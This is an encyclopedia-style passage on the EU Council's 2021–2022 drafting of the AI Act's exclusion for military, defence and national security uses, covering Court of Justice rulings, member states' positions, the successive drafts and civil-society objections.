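# The EU Council's 2022 exclusion of national security from the AI Act

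## The 2021 military exclusion and the treaty rule on national security

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, the institution in which the member states' governments negotiate, adopted it in 2024. Article 2(3) sets out which military, defence and national security uses of AI the Act does not cover. The Commission's draft excluded only military AI. A first Council draft of November 2021 added national security, and on 6 December 2022 the governments agreed on a much broader version of the clause. The governments said the clause only stated a limit that the EU treaties already set. Civil-society groups objected that it exempted AI systems that EU law would otherwise have covered.

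If Article 2 excludes a system from the AI Act, none of the Act's bans or duties apply to it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal describes a law that sorts AI systems by risk. The draft bans a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching their faces against a database. High-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. Most other systems face light transparency duties or none. The rules apply when a company first supplies a system in the EU (placing on the market), when it supplies the system for first use (putting into service),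 and when someone operates it. Other law, such as data protection law or a national constitution, may still restrict an excluded system.

### The Commission's sentence on military AI

Article 2(3) of the Commission's draft excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The word "exclusively" narrowed the exclusion, since the Act would still cover a system that served both an army and a civilian customer. Read literally, though, the word "or" exempted a system that a company had built only for an army, even if a police force later bought it.

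Recital 12 explained the exclusion. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no rules of their own. This one said that military AI should be outside the Act where its use "falls under the exclusive remit of the Common Foreign and Security Policy", the EU's joint foreign and defence policy under Title V of the Treaty on European Union (TEU). That wording is narrower than the article. An army acting for its own government, outside any EU mission, is not obviously carrying out EU policy, so the recital left the exclusion of some military AI unexplained.

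The treaty did not define "military purposes" either. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in The Hague, found "military assets", "military means" and "operations having military or defence implications" in the treaty's provisions on foreign and security policy, but not "military purposes". The paper described two cases that the draft did not settle. In the first, soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission use a face-recognition system that also reads emotions, and it is unclear whether this is a military purpose. In the second, a civilian team uses the same system on an EU security mission, and it is unclear whether the system is covered because the team is civilian or exempt because the mission belongs to the Common Foreign and Security Policy.

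Neither the article nor the recital mentioned national security. The draft excluded military AI and nothing else of the kind, so a lawyer could infer that it covered AI for intelligence services like any other AI. But the Commission apparently considered national security to be outside the regulation "by nature", according to France's remarks in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of governments' comments on the draft. France wanted this in writing because several institutions feared that the EU's Court of Justice would read the law differently. Whether anything is outside an EU law "by nature" depends on the treaty.

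### Article 4(2) TEU and its two readings

The EU may legislate only where the treaties give it the power. Article 4(2) TEU obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of the state, including keeping law and order and safeguarding national security. The article's third sentence adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty does not define national security or specify what "sole responsibility" means for a private company that works for a security service.

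On one reading of the treaty rule, EU law does not apply to any measure that serves national security, whoever carries it out. On the other, EU law exempts only what the state itself does to protect national security, so a company operating on the EU market remains bound by EU rules even when its customer is an intelligence agency. For example, if a firm sells face-recognition software to a domestic intelligence service, both the sale and the agency's use are outside EU law on the first reading. On the second, the agency's own use may be outside EU law, but the firm still has to test and document its product.

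The plain words "sole responsibility" support the purpose reading. So does the fact that security services buy much of their technology, which means rules for suppliers affect what the services can use. The structure of the article weighs against the purpose reading. The article also lists law and order among the state functions that the Union must respect, yet the EU legislates on policing, so respect for a state function cannot by itself exclude EU law. The reply is that only national security gets the extra sentence about sole responsibility. ECNL also argued that the AI Act aims to set minimum common rules for products on the EU market and leaves governments free to shape their security policies. The Commission's proposal fits this argument because it rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the power to make rules for the internal market.

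### The Court of Justice rulings of October 2020

The Court of Justice had already chosen between these readings for another EU law before the Commission published its draft. Its Grand Chamber did so on 6 October 2020, in two judgments on telecommunications data.

According to European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020), the *Privacy International* case began in 2015, when the London-based organisation of that name went to the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal to challenge how British agencies such as GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 acquired and used communications data in bulk. Telecoms companies had to give the agencies traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The tribunal doubted that EU law applied at all, given Article 4 TEU. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital-rights group, combined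 cases from France's Council of State and Belgium's Constitutional Court. The disputed laws in those cases required companies to store such data on all their users so that the authorities could consult it later.

Several governments told the Court that these laws protected national security and that the EU's directive on privacy and electronic communications therefore could not apply to them. The Court disagreed. It read the directive's exclusion of state security as covering only activities of the state itself, whereas telecoms companies store customers' data and pass it on in the course of a business that the directive regulates. The Court also reasoned that Article 15(1) of the directive sets conditions under which states may restrict its rights for the sake of national security, and that these conditions would be pointless if every national security measure were outside the directive.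 It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests under Article 4(2) TEU, but held that the mere purpose of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

Where a government intercepts communications directly and imposes no processing duties on providers, the Court left the matter to national law, including the national constitution, and to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) summarizes the Court's distinction as one between "purely governmental" practices, which are exempt, and practices that involve a private actor, which are not.

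The 2020 judgments apply less automatically to the AI Act than critics of the Council sometimes suggest. In 2006 the Court had ruled that the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to the United States authorities, although airlines are private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* it explained that the 1995 directive was worded differently from the directive at issue in 2020. The 1995 directive had excluded all data processing that concerned public or state security, whoever did the processing. So the 2020 judgments show that Article 4(2) TEU does not, on its own, free private firms from EU duties. They leave unclear whether the EU's legislators may free them by writing a broader exclusion into a new law, although Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion in the final AI Act contradicts the case law.

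The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive covered the national laws, but it did not strike down every kind of surveillance. It rejected the British system, ruling that a state may not make companies transmit everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. It also rejected blanket storage as a standing precaution. But the Court's press release on both judgments, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), lists much that governments may still require of telecoms companies.

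| Measure | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Storing all users' traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit; review by a court or independent body |
| Automated analysis of all users' data | The same kind of threat, with the same kind of review |
| Collecting data in real time | Only on people with a suspected link to terrorism, for a valid reason; prior review, or prompt review in urgent cases |
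| Storing traffic and location data for particular groups or areas | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security; objective, non-discriminatory criteria; a time limit |
| Storing the IP addresses of all senders | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Storing all users' civil identity data | No time limit required |

National security could therefore still justify the most intrusive measures on the list, but a government had to show that there was a threat and accept review. A law that excludes national security from its scope does not itself require either.

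### National security and public security

A threat to national security justified powers that ordinary crime did not, so the Court had to define such a threat. In *La Quadrature du Net* it tied national security to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. National security covers preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social order, especially those, such as terrorism, that directly threaten the state or its people. Public security is the wider field of policing and crime prevention. The Court distinguished the two by the nature and particular seriousness of the threat, so the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, belongs to public security.

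The line between national security and policing matters more for the AI Act than it did for telecoms data, because the Act covers law enforcement and the Commission's draft listed many police systems as high-risk. With national security excluded, whether the Act applies to a piece of software can depend on whether the operation using it is labelled national security or policing.

National security and public security overlap. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU legislation defines public security in very similar terms to national security, as protection against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and that EU law already regulates terrorism and cyberattacks, which can involve both. The remaining difference is largely how severe and immediate the threat is. A court can judge this when it reviews an order to store data, but a company about to put an AI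 product on the market cannot, because the threat that will prompt its use may not exist yet. ECNL similarly argued that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for a bomb threat.

In 2022, the Court twice ruled against governments that wanted to use national security powers to fight crime. In April, in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, an Irish case that began with a murder conviction, it refused to treat even particularly serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security, and it rejected an intermediate category between the two. In September, in *SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland*, it ruled against a German law that made companies store location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten, even though these periods were shorter than in earlier cases. This judgment came eleven weeks before the governments settled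 their position on the AI Act.

### How the draft moved through the Council

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and Council have equal standing (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). Each works out its own position on the Commission's draft. In the Council, the text is drafted by the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work for six months. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, followed by France and then Czechia. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first compromise text on the Act, reports that under Slovenia national officials discussed the draft at eight working-party meetings between July and mid-November. The Presidency asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, received them from 18 member states, and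 then rewrote part of the draft.

After more rounds like this, a text goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, which prepares the ministers' decision. The ministers then adopt a general approach, the Council's agreed position before it negotiates with Parliament. A qualified majority is enough, so no single government has a veto. Once Parliament has its own position, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in closed talks, called the trilogue, to work out a common text. Parliament and the Council must both approve that text before it becomes law.

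## How the Council widened the exclusion, November 2021 to December 2022

The governments adopted the broad version of Article 2(3) under the Czech Presidency, but Slovenia had put national security into the draft a year earlier. France left Slovenia's wording unchanged during its own six-month presidency. The Czech Presidency then removed the word "exclusively", which had kept the exclusion narrow, and added private companies to the clause. Several governments, including Czechia, had already put these ideas in writing in autumn 2021.

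### The governments' comments of autumn 2021

The Council of the European Union's table of written comments, dated 18 November 2021, covers 17 member states. The Council removed some entries before releasing it, so the published positions are incomplete. In the remaining entries, nine governments wanted the Act to expressly exclude national security: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They disagreed about how far the exclusion should go.

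The Netherlands gave the shortest argument, calling national security "an exclusive member state competence". Belgium, Estonia, Latvia and Spain relied on Article 4(2) TEU, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. None of the five discussed whether the clause also covers a private company that sells software to a security service. Belgium, Estonia and Latvia added national security to the Commission's sentence on military AI and kept the word "exclusively". Estonia gave the example of AI that intelligence agencies use, and wanted the Act to apply again if a military system was put to civilian use.

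France's reason was more tactical, namely that the Court of Justice might not share the Commission's view that national security was outside the Act "by nature". France was open to other wording. It also proposed stating that the Act should not stop "homeland security forces" from adapting their AI tools to those of criminal groups, and that its transparency duties should not force anyone to publish information that must stay secret in the public interest. These statements went beyond national security. Fighting criminal groups is mostly police work, which the treaty does not reserve to the member states in the same way.

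Sweden set out the legal problem most fully. Like the others, it started from the treaty clause, but it concluded from the Court's two judgments of October 2020 on telecoms data that, for the Court, the clause "alone may not be sufficient" to keep national security measures outside an EU law. The law itself might need to state what it excluded. Sweden found three faults in the Commission's sentence: it did not mention national security, it did not clearly exempt the relevant activities of companies that the Act otherwise covered, and it did not account for the fact that "very few systems" are developed exclusively for defence or national security.

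As a replacement, Sweden proposed a formula from the Council's position of February 2021 on the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned successor to the directive that the Court had interpreted in 2020. The formula excludes activities outside the scope of EU law "and in any event" activities concerning national security and defence, whether a state or a non-state actor carries them out. Sweden's comment shows that at least one government wanted a clause because it doubted that the Court would find the same limit in the treaty alone. This weakens the argument that the Council merely restated the treaty.

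Czechia read the Commission's draft as exempting a security agency only when the agency built a system itself. A system the agency bought would be on the market and would have to meet the Act's requirements. "This concept is not acceptable", the Czech government wrote. It also argued that "exclusively" was hard to apply even to military systems, since an air and space defence system could also be used against a natural object on a collision course. It suggested exempting systems developed or used "predominantly" to safeguard national security or defence, and it too pointed to the ePrivacy formula. Denmark asked for an exclusion that would apply whether a public or a private entity carried out the activity, and for a guarantee that governments would not have to disclose information if doing so went against their essential security interests.

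Slovakia treated the position of private suppliers as an open legal question, while Czechia and Denmark wanted to settle it through drafting. Slovakia asked the Council's Legal Service for an opinion on whether the EU had the power to adopt the proposal. It feared a successful court challenge like those that had struck down EU rules on data flows and data retention. The areas it considered doubtful included the dual use of AI systems for military purposes and the "supply of AI systems to national security bodies by private actors". The Presidencies' cover notes to the later drafts do not mention any such opinion.

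A few governments sought a narrower exclusion or stayed neutral. Malta objected even to the military exclusion. It wanted the Act to cover military systems and to allow exemptions only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. Poland's proposal is in rather unclear English, but it appears to limit the military exclusion where a system affects civilians. Finland, whose views were still preliminary, asked only that the Act clarify its relation to national security. It also explained that a line based on technology would fail because the same kind of image recognition can pick out members of an ethnic minority or help a car tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

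### Slovenia's narrow version

In the Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 November 2021, Slovenia told ambassadors and ministers that the explicit exclusion of national security was the main change to the Act's scope. The report gave Article 4(2) as the reason but cited the wrong treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A week later, the Council circulated the draft itself, which cited the right treaty. For Article 2(3), Slovenia chose the cautious wording that Belgium and Estonia had proposed, which excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes".

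This met part of the Czech objection, because a security agency could now buy a system a company had built only for national security. But the word "exclusively" still left any product the company also sold to the police or to private customers outside the exclusion. The draft also did not mention private entities or include the Swedish formula.

Slovenia also rewrote Recital 12. It dropped the Commission's reference to the EU's common foreign and security policy and justified the military exclusion on a new ground, that public international law already governs defence and is the better place for rules on AI and lethal force. The recital added that a system developed exclusively for military purposes would come under the Act if used for anything else. It did not say the same of national security systems, and justified their exclusion only by the treaty rule that national security is the sole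 responsibility of each member state.

France took over the Presidency in January 2022. It redrafted Articles 8 to 85, which Slovenia had mostly left unchanged, and on 17 June presented the first consolidated text of the whole Act. Article 2(3) kept Slovenia's wording, including the word "exclusively". France had argued for a national security exclusion as a member state, but it did not widen Slovenia's version during its Presidency.

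### The Czech options paper

Czechia was due to take over the Council presidency on 1 July. It set out its plan for the next stage in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), dated 17 June, the same day as the French text. Czechia listed national security as one of four main open issues, along with the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, and enforcement. According to the paper, a "vast majority" of the governments strongly supported an explicit exclusion, although some wanted the concept clarified further. Czechia gave the governments four versions of Article 2(3) to discuss on 5 July.

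| Option | Systems excluded | "Exclusively" | Czechia's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developed or used for military or national security purposes | Kept | The current French text |
| 1 | Developed or used for those purposes | Deleted | Could create some ambiguity about which systems are excluded |
| 2 | Placed on the market or put into service for those purposes | Kept | Development is outside the Act anyway |
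| 3 | Placed on the market or put into service for those purposes | Deleted | Could create the same ambiguity as option 1 |

The governments had two decisions to make. One was whether the exclusion should depend on how a company developed a system or on the purpose for which the company supplied it. The purpose of supply was the better fit, because the Act regulates the sale and use of AI but largely not its development. The other was whether to keep the word "exclusively", and Czechia itself warned of the risk of dropping it. The word makes clear that the Act covers a product supplied to both intelligence services and police forces. Without it, the clause leaves this unsettled, because such a product has both an excluded purpose and a regulated one.

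Options 2 and 3 had a gap that the paper did not mention. Both replaced "developed or used" with words about supply, so neither addressed how a security agency used a system it already had. The Czech Presidency spent the next four months filling this gap.

### The drafts of July, September and October 2022

According to the Council's cover note to the third draft, the Presidency wrote a second draft after the 5 July debate, using the options with the widest support on each of the four issues. The governments discussed that draft on 20 July. The Council's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) sets it out in a table for written comments by 2 September.

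On the purpose of supply, the new Article 2(3) in the July draft followed option 3 of the June paper. It dropped "exclusively" and excluded systems "if and insofar" as they were placed on the market or put into service for an excluded activity. It also went further than any of the paper's four options, which concerned one adverb and two verbs. A new clause excluded activities outside the scope of EU law "and in any event" those concerning military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity that carried them out. Sweden had proposed this formula and Czechia had cited it in autumn 2021.

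Two further additions covered the use of AI systems and their output. The Act also applies to providers and users outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. The July draft therefore exempted systems that nobody had supplied in the EU but whose output was used there for military, defence or national security activities. A new Article 2(3a) then exempted "entities carrying out activities" of these kinds from the Act's duties for users.

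Recital 12 now dealt with the ambiguity that Czechia had warned about. If a company supplied a system both for national security and for other purposes, such as law enforcement, it had to comply with the Act. But this was not to prevent national security and defence agencies, or entities acting on their behalf, from using the system for their own purposes. The recital also closed the gap in Slovenia's version. Anyone who used a national security system for public security or law enforcement would bring it under the Act and have to make it compliant. These limits on the exclusion are substantial and answer much of the objection to deleting "exclusively", but they appeared only in a recital, not in the article itself.

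In the third draft, which the governments discussed in two parts on 22 and 29 September, the Council left Article 2(3) unchanged but reworked its explanation and moved it into a separate recital, -12a, which treated military, defence and national security purposes together. Using a system for another purpose, temporarily or permanently, would bring it under the Act. A new sentence covered the reverse case, in which an agency takes a system marketed for civilian or police use and uses it for national security, "with or without modification". The Act would not apply to the system for that use.

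The fourth draft, of 19 October, added use to Article 2(3) itself, which now excluded systems placed on the market, put into service or used for the listed activities, with or without modification. In its cover note, the Council of the European Union presented the addition as a minor change for consistency. It said that Article 2(3) should mention use because Article 1 already listed it among the things the Act regulates, and that the separate Article 2(3a) was no longer necessary.

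The October wording widened the exclusion in one respect and narrowed it in another. Article 2(3a) had lifted only the duties of users, such as the duty to operate a system according to its instructions. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, and a ban was arguably not a "user's obligation". Including "used" in Article 2(3) made it clear that the bans did not apply either. But Article 2(3a), read literally, had freed an entity from users' duties because of the kind of work it did, so an agency with both intelligence and police tasks might have claimed the exemption for all of them. The new wording linked the exemption to the purpose of each use.

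### Agreement in Coreper and adoption

The governments discussed the fourth draft on 25 October and 8 November and sent final written remarks. The Presidency then prepared the last version, which went to the ambassadors in Coreper on 18 November. The Council's note to the ministers records that Coreper "unanimously agreed" to forward the text unchanged, although a qualified majority would have been enough. Even Malta, which had opposed exempting military systems a year earlier, agreed. Because the vote was on the whole Act, it does not prove that every government liked Article 2(3).

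At the meeting, France demanded that the exclusion be kept "at all costs". All the governments supported the text, so the European Parliament was more likely to threaten the exclusion. Its committees planned to vote on their own version in the first quarter of 2023. The telecommunications ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022.

Article 2(3) kept the form of the October draft. It excludes AI systems from the Act "if and insofar" as anyone supplies or uses them, modified or not, for activities "which fall outside the scope of Union law" and, "in any event", for "activities concerning military, defence or national security". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A second paragraph extends it to systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there for such activities.

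The note to the ministers lists the change under the heading "Clarification of the scope", as an "explicit reference" to an exclusion. That is a fair description of what Slovenia did in 2021, if one accepts that the treaty already placed national security outside the Act, but it fits the 2022 wording less well. The words "in any event" make the exclusion apply even to a national security activity that a court considers to be within the scope of EU law. A clause that only restated the treaty limit could have stopped after "outside the scope of Union law". The governments' best reply is that lawmakers often name an example to prevent disputes, and that after the 2020 judgments they had good reason to expect one. But the extra words were meant to avoid a dispute about what the treaty covers by making the exclusion apply whatever the answer.

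### The reasons in recital -12a

The general approach justifies the defence and national security exclusions separately. For military and defence purposes, recital -12a cites Article 4(2) TEU and the special character of the member states' and the EU's defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The recital therefore describes international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military and defence activities. The September draft did not yet cite Article 4(2) for the defence exclusion and based it only on defence policy and international law.

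The Council of the European Union gave two grounds for excluding national security. The first is the treaty argument that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. The second is "the specific nature and operational needs of national security activities", together with the national rules that apply to them. Slovenia's recital had contained only the first ground, and the Czech Presidency added the second in July 2022.

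These grounds support different conclusions. If the treaty leaves the EU no power over an activity, the needs of the people who carry it out are irrelevant. Operational needs matter only where the EU could have legislated, as a reason for lawmakers not to do so. A government can hold both views, and a recital may list a practical reason in case the legal one fails.

For defence, the recital names international law as the body of law that applies in place of the Act, although international law has few rules for much of an army's everyday software. For national security, the recital refers to "specific national rules" without naming any or requiring that they exist. It also does not explain why a private supplier should benefit from a responsibility that the treaty gives to the state. The July draft had protected the freedom of security and defence agencies "and entities acting on their behalf"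 to use systems that the Act otherwise covered. By November, the final text went further, protecting any entity that carried out security or defence activities, whatever its type, and no longer mentioned acting on an agency's behalf.

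## What the December 2022 text left out, and the objections to it

The table illustrates the effect of the general approach by showing whether the AI Act applies in five situations involving one product. The product is software that compares live video from cameras in a public square with a watchlist of faces. The drafts of the Act treat such software as high-risk, so the company that makes it must test and document it. They also let police use it live in public places only for a few listed purposes. The table assumes a civilian intelligence service, since a military one might have come under the Commission's exclusion.

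| Situation | Commission's draft, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Words that decide the 2022 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds the software for an intelligence service | Applies | Does not apply | "placed on the market, put into service, or used" (Article 2(3)) |
| The service buys it off the shelf | Applies | Applies to the company's general sales, not to the service's use | "with or without modification" (Article 2(3) and recital -12a) |
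| A private contractor runs it for the service | Applies | Does not apply to that work | "regardless of the type of entity" (Article 2(3)) |
| Police use it against ordinary crime | Applies | Applies | "law enforcement or public security purposes" (recital -12a) |
| The company sells it for both police and intelligence work | Applies | Applies to the company and the police, not to the service's use | "one or more non excluded purposes" (recital -12a) |

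All five answers for 2021 follow from the Commission's decision to exclude only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", since the police and civilian intelligence services are not military. Where the intelligence service is the customer, the answer is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Commission apparently believed that national security was already outside the Act. A court might have accepted that for the service's own use of the software. The company and the contractor would have had a weaker claim to an exemption, given the Court's 2020 judgments on telecoms firms.

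Under the general approach, software built to order for the service is the clearest case of exclusion, since Article 2(3) excludes both the supply and the use. In March 2022, ECNL had asked, about military systems, whether the exclusion covers a product that a company develops before any government has ordered it. Under the new wording, it does if the company then supplies the product for an excluded purpose.

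If the service instead buys a product that the company already sells to airports and stadiums, the company has had to meet the Act's requirements, but the service does not have to follow the rules for users. The service can also alter the software, for instance by lowering the score at which two faces count as a match, without taking on the provider's duties that another customer might acquire by making a substantial change. The last sentence of recital -12a is loosely worded and, read literally, puts the whole "system" outside the Act once someone uses it for national security. The words "if and insofar" in the article support a narrower reading, under which the company keeps its duties towards its other customers.

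A government contractor is exempt only for its national security work. If it keeps images from that work to improve a product for shops, the Act applies to that product as usual. A contractor outside the EU that analyses video and sends back only the matches is also exempt, under the second paragraph of Article 2(3). It is less clear whether a company needs a government contract to be exempt. The operator of a nuclear power station could argue that it runs face recognition at its gates to protect the country from sabotage. The article does not require a state mandate, but a court would probably look for one, because the Court of Justice ties national security to the functions of the state.

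The Act still covers police work against ordinary crime. Under the Council's text, police may use live face recognition to look for a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and is on the EU's arrest-warrant list, or at least five years if it is not on the list. They also need a national law that permits the practice and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Article 5 also lets police use the software to prevent a terrorist attack, under these conditions. But terrorism is also the Court's standard example of a threat to national security. The text has no rule for deciding whether a counter-terrorism operation counts as police work or as national security, in which case Article 2(3) removes the conditions.

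Police might also borrow software that a company built for the intelligence service. Under recital -12a, they would have to make it comply with the Act, even if they used it only temporarily. That may be hard, because they would need records of how the company trained and tested the software, and the Act did not require the company to keep them.

Whether the Act covers a product sold for both police and intelligence work depends on the recital, which a court would probably use to interpret "if and insofar". A company might try to split the product into a police edition and an intelligence edition with the same code. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions and sales materials, so whether the intelligence edition needs testing could depend on how the company labels it.

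### Banned systems under a national security label

In its March 2022 paper, ECNL warned that AI systems the Act bans as an unacceptable risk could be "resuscitated" or "recycled" for national security. Seven other organisations signed the paper, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, returned to the subject while the Act was being negotiated.

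The warning is correct as a reading of the text, because Article 2(3) exempts national security from the bans as well as from the Act's other rules. How much this matters varies from ban to ban. For example, the general approach forbids anyone, public or private, to score people on their social behaviour if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, but an intelligence service could do this without breaking the Act.

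ECNL's example, live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, is weaker because the Act already allowed police to do that. In that case, the exclusion removes the requirement for prior authorisation and the other conditions. ECNL cited a warning from the EU's data protection authorities that the exceptions to the ban were wide enough to justify almost continuous use. The ban also covered only law enforcement authorities and those acting on their behalf, so it might not have bound an intelligence service even without Article 2(3). ECNL noted an argument that it would have, because the Act defines law enforcement authorities to include public authorities that guard against threats to public security.

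The governments answered only indirectly, through recital -12a, which mentions national rules on security work and brings police use back under the Act. The exclusion does not itself authorise any use of AI, since an intelligence service still needs a legal basis in national law and must respect the European Convention on Human Rights. Those limits can stop an abusive system, but often only after someone has discovered it and gone to court. A ban would have set the same limit in every member state, and the service and its suppliers would have known it beforehand.

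### Private firms and the treaty

In October 2022, Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, argued in a legal opinion for ECNL that the exclusion went further than the treaty requires, above all for private firms. The opinion also dealt with a planned convention on AI by the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, where negotiators were considering a similar exclusion. Presenting the opinion, ECNL argued that lawmakers were exempting national security, defence and transnational law enforcement, the fields in which AI arguably threatens fundamental rights most.

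The Court's 2020 judgments support the objection based on the treaty, since selling face-recognition software is at least as commercial as storing telecoms customers' data. ECNL had also argued in March that the member states share responsibility for "freedom, security and justice" with the EU, and that the European Council, where heads of government meet, had asked them in its Hague and Stockholm programmes to consider the security of the whole Union. This argument is weaker, because shared responsibility explains why the EU may legislate on policing but does not cancel the treaty's separate sentence on national security, and a political programme cannot amend a treaty.

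A government could concede Korff's point and still defend the exclusion. The treaty could allow an exemption for private firms without requiring one, and the Court's 2006 ruling on passenger data suggests that lawmakers may write one. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, because a supplier's technical documentation or an entry in the Act's public database could reveal an intelligence service's capabilities.

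The Council dealt with a similar worry about the police more narrowly, by keeping police systems under the Act and adjusting particular duties to protect "sensitive operational data". It could have treated suppliers to intelligence services the same way, dropping the duty to publish and keeping the tests for accuracy and security. ECNL described the Act's requirements as "very basic" and warned that exempting whole sectors risked putting unreliable systems into extremely sensitive settings. It is hard to see why an intelligence service would want less accurate software, though it might well object to a national regulator inspecting it.

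ECNL's proposed amendment reflected this distinction by limiting any national security exemption to systems "used exclusively by Member States" and keeping EU law in force for activities already subject to it. Under this wording, the private contractor in the example could not have counted on an exemption.

### An undefined term

Article 3 of the general approach defines more than fifty terms, including "law enforcement" and "publicly accessible space", but not "national security". Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) had already called the term "extremely vague" in *Proposed EU AI Act*, their commentary on Slovenia's draft. They feared that each government would interpret it differently and so undermine a law meant to harmonise the rules. They accepted that EU laws often contain exceptions for national security, but said these are usually well defined and limited to specific situations,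 such as restrictions on particular user rights.

The term "national security" is harder to apply because the work it covers overlaps with policing. In the general approach, law enforcement includes "the prevention of threats to public security", which intelligence services also do to some extent. ECNL cited a 2014 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, who found the work of intelligence services more "intertwined" with police work than ever before. It also cited Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally for national security only, but authorities allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement.

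Even the critics did not always distinguish national security from public security. EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, from early 2022, called a French proposal a "national security loophole". The proposal let law enforcement bodies start using a high-risk system in urgent cases and obtain authorisation later. But France had written "exceptional reasons of public security", and such police use stayed under the Act.

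The general approach did not define national security, but the Court had done so in 2020, and national courts could apply that definition to Article 2(3). A definition in the Act might also have led governments to complain that the EU was deciding what their security required. However, the Court's definition depends on how serious a threat is, and the general approach does not require anyone to show that a threat exists.

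### No replacement for the lost safeguards

Article 2(3) sets no conditions on the use of AI comparable to those the Court had set for storing everyone's telecoms data. ECNL wanted every national security exemption to pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) reports a more concrete demand from Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots for risk and impact assessments before anyone deploys an AI system for national security and throughout its use.

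Governments can reply that supervising intelligence services is also a national responsibility. If the EU has no power over how a service protects the state, it cannot order that service to carry out an impact assessment either. This is a good answer about the service's own conduct, and it means objectors must argue their case in each national parliament. But it does not justify exempting suppliers from testing, which the EU could have required under its power to regulate the internal market.

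The Council's rules for police also make the exclusion harder to defend. They required prior authorisation for live face recognition, and limits on the time, place and people concerned. An intelligence service could use the same cameras in the same square without any of these safeguards, unless national law imposed them.

### The letter of 17 October 2022

Seven weeks before the ministers' vote, ten organisations wrote to Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitisation, and to the EU's telecoms ministers. The signatories included ECNL, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. National security was one of several complaints in their letter, Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022). The organisations also wanted to ban all remote biometric identification, live or from recordings, by any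 user, and they opposed draft provisions exempting police and migration authorities from registering their use of high-risk systems.

On Article 2(3), the organisations warned that public authorities could use intrusive AI, including for mass surveillance, without special safeguards whenever someone invoked national security. They proposed replacing the "blanket exemption" with one for "AI systems falling outside of the scope of Union law". Their letter described the clause as excluding systems "developed or used" for national security, but the July draft had already dropped those words and added the phrase about the scope of Union law. In practice, the organisations were asking the Council to keep that phrase and delete the national security exclusion.

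The text the ministers adopted excludes both activities outside the scope of Union law and, "in any event", those that concern national security. Under the letter's version, a court would have had to decide whether a contractor running face recognition for an intelligence service is outside EU law, and after the 2020 judgments the contractor would probably have lost. Under the adopted version, the court would not have to decide this, because the contractor's work concerns national security and is therefore exempt. The two versions may well lead to the same result for the service's own use of the software.

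The letter's version had a precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which also excludes activities outside the scope of Union law. But suppliers could not have told from the wording which activities those were, and governments would have faced the litigation that France and Sweden had wanted to prevent. It also would not have created safeguards for whatever remained outside the Act, so the organisations' proposal addressed the objection about private firms much better than the one about missing safeguards. The Czech Presidency's fourth draft, dated two days after the letter, kept "in any event".

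### AlgorithmWatch and the German government

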